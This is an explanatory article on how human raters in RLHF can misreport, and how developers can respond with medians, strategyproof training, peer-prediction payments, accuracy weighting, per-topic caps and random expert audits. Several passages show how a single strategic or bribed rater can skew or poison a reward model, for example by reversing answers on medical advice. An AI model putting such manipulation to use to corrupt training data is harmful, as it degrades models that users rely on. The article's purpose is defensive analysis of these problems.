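Some raters misreport to earn more. On a project that asks for personal opinions, a rater whose bonus depends on agreeing with the others may report what she expects them to choose. She doesn't care how the model turns out, so the developer can solve the problem by changing the payment rule.

Other raters want to influence the model. They may want it to favour their politics, their profession or a company that has bribed them. The developer can combine ratings in a way that makes lying less useful to these raters, instead of trying to pay them more than they would gain by lying.

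Raters may also want to do damage, like the contractor who told Cox that they deliberately chose the worst output. The developer can limit how many of such a person's ratings enter the training data and look for the bad ones afterwards, but may have nothing to offer that would make the person honest. A separate field of research studies attacks on training data in general and looks for training methods that still work when an attacker has corrupted part of the data.

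### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Suppose five raters each say how many sentences of warning a medical answer should contain, and they want 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. If the developer uses the mean and everyone reports honestly, the result is 5. The rater who wants 9 can report 29 instead, which raises the total from 25 to 45 and the mean to 9.

The median, or middle value, is also 5, and it stays at 5 whether he reports 9 or 29. He can change it only by reporting a number below 5, which would move it further from 9. The median is therefore *strategyproof* if each rater prefers results closer to their own number, meaning that no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority can still manipulate it, since three raters who agree to report 29 would make the median 29.

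Raters who compare responses don't state numbers, so Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the idea to RLHF. In their model, each rater has a weight for every feature of a response, such as its detail or its warmth. A response's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into choices. A strategic rater, who chooses as if she had different weights, cares only about how well the trained model's responses score by her real ones. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever data the others submit,

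her expected score from the trained model if she is truthful ≥ her expected score if she misreports

In one of their examples, a developer picks the response style with the highest total score from two raters. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. A balanced style has 0.5 of each, while a detailed style has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater can get the detailed style chosen by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail.

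| What the first rater reports | Style | First rater's reported score | Second rater's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The truth | Detailed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A dislike of warmth | Balanced | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A dislike of warmth | Detailed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Her lie makes the developer choose the detailed style. Her own score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

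### How one rater can ruin the result

The loss can be much larger. Suppose a developer must choose between two styles. The first is accurate, and four raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, so it is worth 4 to them in total. The second is inaccurate and full of emojis, which nobody cares about, but it also has a small amount of something that a fifth rater likes, worth 0.01 to her. If she falsely reports a weight slightly above 4 for emojis, the developer chooses the second style, and the raters' true total falls from 4 to 0.01.

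Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a single strategic rater among k can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater has to express a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, but she can fake one by choosing very consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with a 1-point preference chooses the favoured response 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 4-point preference chooses it 98 per cent of the time. If the developer capped every weight at 1, the four raters who want accuracy would outvote the strategic rater.

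The proof applies to a method that fits separate weights for each rater and then adds up their scores. Ordinary reward modelling, which fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it combines preferences in the same way as the Borda count, an election rule that gives candidates a point for each rival ranked below them. Voters can help their favourite under that rule by ranking its main rival last, even if they don't think that rival is the worst candidate.

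### What strategyproofness costs

A strategyproof method would remove the temptation to exaggerate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it can also produce a poor model. With k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the total value that the best model would give them. Their proof treats training as an election, with the raters as voters and the possible models as candidates:

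1. If a training method is strategyproof, then so is an election that always picks the same winner as the method.
2. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s, a strategyproof election must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two candidates.
3. Suppose it always follows the first of five raters. She values model X at 1 and model Y at 0.99, while the other four value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method picks X, worth 1 in total, although Y is worth 4.99.
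4. If the method can only ever choose between the same two models, it fails whenever the raters all want something else.

Choosing the deciding rater by lottery doesn't help. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite model, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and all five value the same compromise model at 0.99. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, worth 1 in total, even though the compromise is worth 4.95.

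The 1/k limit describes the worst case. When raters mostly want the same thing, following any one of them loses little.

### A median for comparisons

Kleine Buening and colleagues get round the limit by assuming that the worst cases don't arise. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of error. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the rater's choices most probable.)
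2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

The method assumes that a rater's score is a weighted sum of features the developer knows, and that the developer can change each feature of the model's responses without changing the others. In practice, features are often linked (more detail usually means more length), and a rater might then lie about one to influence another. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the whole range of models that could result.

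Under these assumptions, the method is approximately strategyproof. If there are d features and each rater judges n comparisons, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling n halves it. A rater can still gain by lying because estimation errors can give a median weight the wrong sign, and a well-chosen lie might correct the sign.

The trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount that grows with

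√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Hiring four times as many raters halves the first term but quadruples the second. To keep the second term steady, each rater would have to judge 16 times as many comparisons.

Strategyproofness also doesn't deter raters who want the model to give bad answers. In this theory, a rater is truthful if she reports which responses she wants the model to give. If C wants the model to give bad medical advice, her reversed answers are truthful in that sense, and a strategyproof method gives her no reason to change them. The theory suits a project like Community Alignment, which asks people what they prefer. When the task has a right answer, a median can still limit the harm C does by outvoting her, provided that most of the medical raters are honest.

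### Paying raters by comparison with each other

When raters misreport to earn more, the remedy is a payment rule under which honesty earns the most. Paying a rater for agreeing with a colleague requires no answer key, but it can reward lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show why in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, using an example about product reviews that applies equally well to AI responses.

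Suppose half of the responses are good and half are bad, and a rater finds a good one acceptable 85 per cent of the time and a bad one 45 per cent of the time. If she finds a response unacceptable, there is still a 54 per cent chance that a colleague will find it acceptable. A rater who is paid only for agreeing with her colleague can therefore expect to earn more by reporting "acceptable", against her own judgement.

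Their alternative pays her for how well her report predicts the colleague's:

1. She reports "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
2. The developer uses her report to calculate the chance that the colleague will report "acceptable". It is 71 per cent if she reported "acceptable" and 54 per cent if she reported "unacceptable".
3. The colleague reports without seeing her answer.
4. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the developer had given to the colleague's actual report.

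If a rater found the response unacceptable, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. The developer can add a fixed amount to each payment so that no rater owes money. Raters who read carefully also make better predictions, so the developer can encourage effort by paying more per point.

The same adjustment can outweigh a rater's stake in a false report, but only up to a size the developer chooses in advance. In this example, each point has to be worth about $14.50 to outweigh a $1 gain from one false report of "acceptable". Anyone who reports "acceptable" then earns about $13 more if the colleague agrees than if he doesn't. Averaging a rater's scores against several colleagues would make her pay depend less on luck.

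The developer needs good estimates of all these probabilities. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose a rule that needs much less advance information. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, much as kappa does:

payment = agreement on this item (1 or 0) − agreement expected from the two raters' answers to other items

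Raters who always choose left agree with each other every time, but the rule counts that agreement as expected, so they earn nothing. Raters who choose by coin toss also earn nothing on average. The table shows the rule's results for comparisons where left and right are shuffled, a careful rater is right 95 per cent of the time, and raters make mistakes independently.

| Rater | Colleague | Agreement | Average payment in points |
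|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 90.5% | 0.405 |
| Like A (guesses on 40%) | Careful | 77% | 0.27 |
| Careful, but reverses every answer | Careful | 9.5% | −0.405 |
| Careful, but reverses every answer | Does the same | 90.5% | 0.405 |
| Like B (favours length) | Careful | 77% | 0.27 |
| Like B (favours length) | Like B | 100% | 0.5 |

Rater A would earn 135 more points over 1,000 comparisons by reading carefully. If she values the extra time at $5, each point must be worth a little over 3.7 cents to make careful reading worthwhile. At that rate, lying on 200 medical comparisons would cost C about $6.67 if her colleagues were careful and honest. The developer could impose this cost without medical gold questions, but a $500 bribe would still outweigh it.

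### Collusion and shared mistakes

Both payment rules make honesty a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, because it holds only if the other raters are honest. If everyone reverses their answers, they earn the same as if everyone told the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters won't collude like this, because they don't know whom the developer will compare them with.

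A better payment formula may not solve the problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) studies a large class of payment rules that don't require knowing in advance how common each answer should be. It proves that under these rules, raters can never earn more by being honest than by agreeing to swap the labels in certain ways.

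A few trusted raters can break such an arrangement. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each item has even a small chance of going to someone who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The developer could create that chance by mixing staff in with the other raters. But the result assumes that raters care only about pay and effort, so it doesn't cover someone with a stake in the model.

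Shared errors are harder to deal with because nobody has to arrange them. Two raters like B earn 0.5 points per comparison, more than two careful raters do. A careful rater whose colleagues all favour length earns 0.27, and could raise this to 0.5 by copying their rule, which also takes less time than reading. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites earlier work on the same weakness, in which raters can earn more by coordinating on a signal the developer didn't intend than by reporting honestly.

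### Whether people notice that honesty pays

Researchers first tested payment by peer comparison in 2014, with workers on Mechanical Turk. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the workers could see what each combination of answers would earn, and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more than the truth. Workers with no financial incentive to be honest told the truth more often.

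*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) appears to describe the same experiment and points out two limitations. The task took little effort, so laziness wasn't a problem under fixed pay, and the researchers told workers about the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* also mentions a study in which uninformative answers didn't seem to be a problem. The experiment shows that people can find a profitable lie, but it can't show whether they recognise when honesty is most profitable, because honesty wasn't the most profitable strategy in that game.

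Some probably won't. Miller and colleagues warn that honest raters will sometimes lose money by chance and may blame their honesty. In their example, there is a 54 per cent chance that a rater who honestly reports "unacceptable" would have earned more by lying, so a rater who judged the rule by its most common result would learn to lie. Honesty pays better on average only because she loses more by lying when the colleague also reports "unacceptable" than she gains by lying when the colleague doesn't.

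Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honesty was the best response to such payments. This suggests that not everyone saw at first that honesty paid best, though it doesn't show how many raters would lie because they wrongly thought lying paid more. A developer who uses these payments should explain that honesty pays best and, as Miller and colleagues suggest, ask outside experts to confirm it, since few raters will check the mathematics.

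### Giving less weight to inaccurate raters

A developer can also pay raters in influence instead of money. In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each rater states the probability that one response is better than the other. The developer combines these probabilities, giving some raters more weight than others, and trains the model. It then observes which response customers prefer, recorded as 1 or 0, and updates each rater's weight:

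new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α controls how quickly weights fall. Suppose a rater thinks customers have a 70 per cent chance of preferring the first response. Her expected squared error is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A rater who reported honestly on comparisons like this one would finish with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated.

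Hao and Duan prove that raters do best by reporting truthfully under this rule, and that over many rounds the combined ratings do about as well as the most accurate single rater. They also find that raters would lie under a median. This differs from the work on strategyproof training because Hao and Duan assume raters want weight for its own sake. Such a rater would report whatever she expected to be the middle answer, so that the developer would use hers. The raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model care about what the trained model does, so the median discourages them from lying.

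C probably cares about the model too. Suppose customers always prefer the better response, and A, B and C report only 0 or 1. Each is wrong on a fifth of the comparisons, so all three have an average squared error of 0.2 and lose weight at the same rate. A could halve her error by reporting 0.5 whenever she hasn't read the responses. C would lose more weight if the developer kept a separate weight for medical questions and customers could recognise bad medical advice, but many customers might prefer a reassuring answer that is false. Hao and Duan tested their rule on randomly generated preferences, so it is unclear how people would respond to it.

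### Limiting what one rater can do

Whatever the motive for misreporting, the developer should begin by assigning comparisons at random, because a rater who can choose her tasks can choose the topic she wants to distort. Suppose three randomly chosen raters judge each comparison, and 2 per cent of the workforce lies about medicine while everyone else answers correctly. The liars then outvote the others on about 0.1 per cent of medical comparisons. If 20 per cent lie, they outvote the others on about 10 per cent.

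Random assignment also makes collusion harder. When a rater's pay depends on another rater's report, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the other rater only after everyone has submitted their ratings.

A limit on each rater's share of the data works best when applied to each topic separately. In a batch of 100,000 comparisons, C's 200 medical ratings are a tiny share of the total but could be all the ratings on one drug. If she can supply at most 5 per cent of the ratings on a topic, at least 190 of every 200 come from other people. If those 190 are right, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the data put the better response 2.9 points ahead. The limit fails if C can open more accounts, so the developer also has to check identities. It can be expensive in a specialist field where few qualified people are available.

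Before assigning work, the developer can ask raters about employers, investments and other interests that the model's answers might affect. A doctor who advises a drug company could then rate most medical comparisons but not those about that company's products. However, a rater who has taken a bribe probably won't disclose it, and one who wants to do damage may have no such interests.

In a random expert audit, the developer picks comparisons at random after raters have submitted them, and experts judge those comparisons again. The audit doesn't depend on raters' declarations. Raters can't know in advance which comparisons will be audited, so they can't save their honest answers for those, as they might for gold questions they recognise.

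If doctors audit 20 of C's 200 medical ratings, they will find all 20 wrong. If she lies on only 10 of the 200, the audit has a 66 per cent chance of including at least one lie, and a single lie could easily pass for an honest mistake. Audits therefore limit how much C can lie without attracting attention, but they may miss occasional lies.

Having a supervisor check workers directly also becomes expensive as the workforce grows. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) shows that the number of checks needed to keep workers accurate rises in proportion to the number of workers. The paper proposes a hierarchy in which each worker shares one task with every worker directly below, and workers lose money when they disagree with the person above them. If everyone oversees ten people, three levels contain 1,110 workers, but the supervisor has to judge at most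 ten tasks.

The hierarchy needs enough capable workers and tasks whose answers a supervisor can verify. It is designed to reward effort, not to stop raters with a stake in the answer from misreporting. If C were near the top, the people directly below her would lose money for giving the right answer on a shared medical question. The developer would need to audit the upper levels more heavily on any topic where raters might have a stake.

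### What these measures do for A and B

A strategyproof training method gives A no reason to read. The theory assumes that raters already know what they prefer and only decide whether to report it, but A often hasn't formed a preference. It would help to base her pay on how her ratings compare with those of careful colleagues, or on the results of an audit. Limiting her share of the ratings would spread the same guessing across more raters if her replacements also skip the reading.

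B already reports what he believes, so making honesty more profitable won't correct him. If three of five raters share his liking for length, the median weight on length will come from one of them. Payment by comparison may even reward the three for their mistake. A conflict-of-interest check won't flag B, because he gains nothing from longer answers. An expert audit can find his errors, but only training will stop him from making them.
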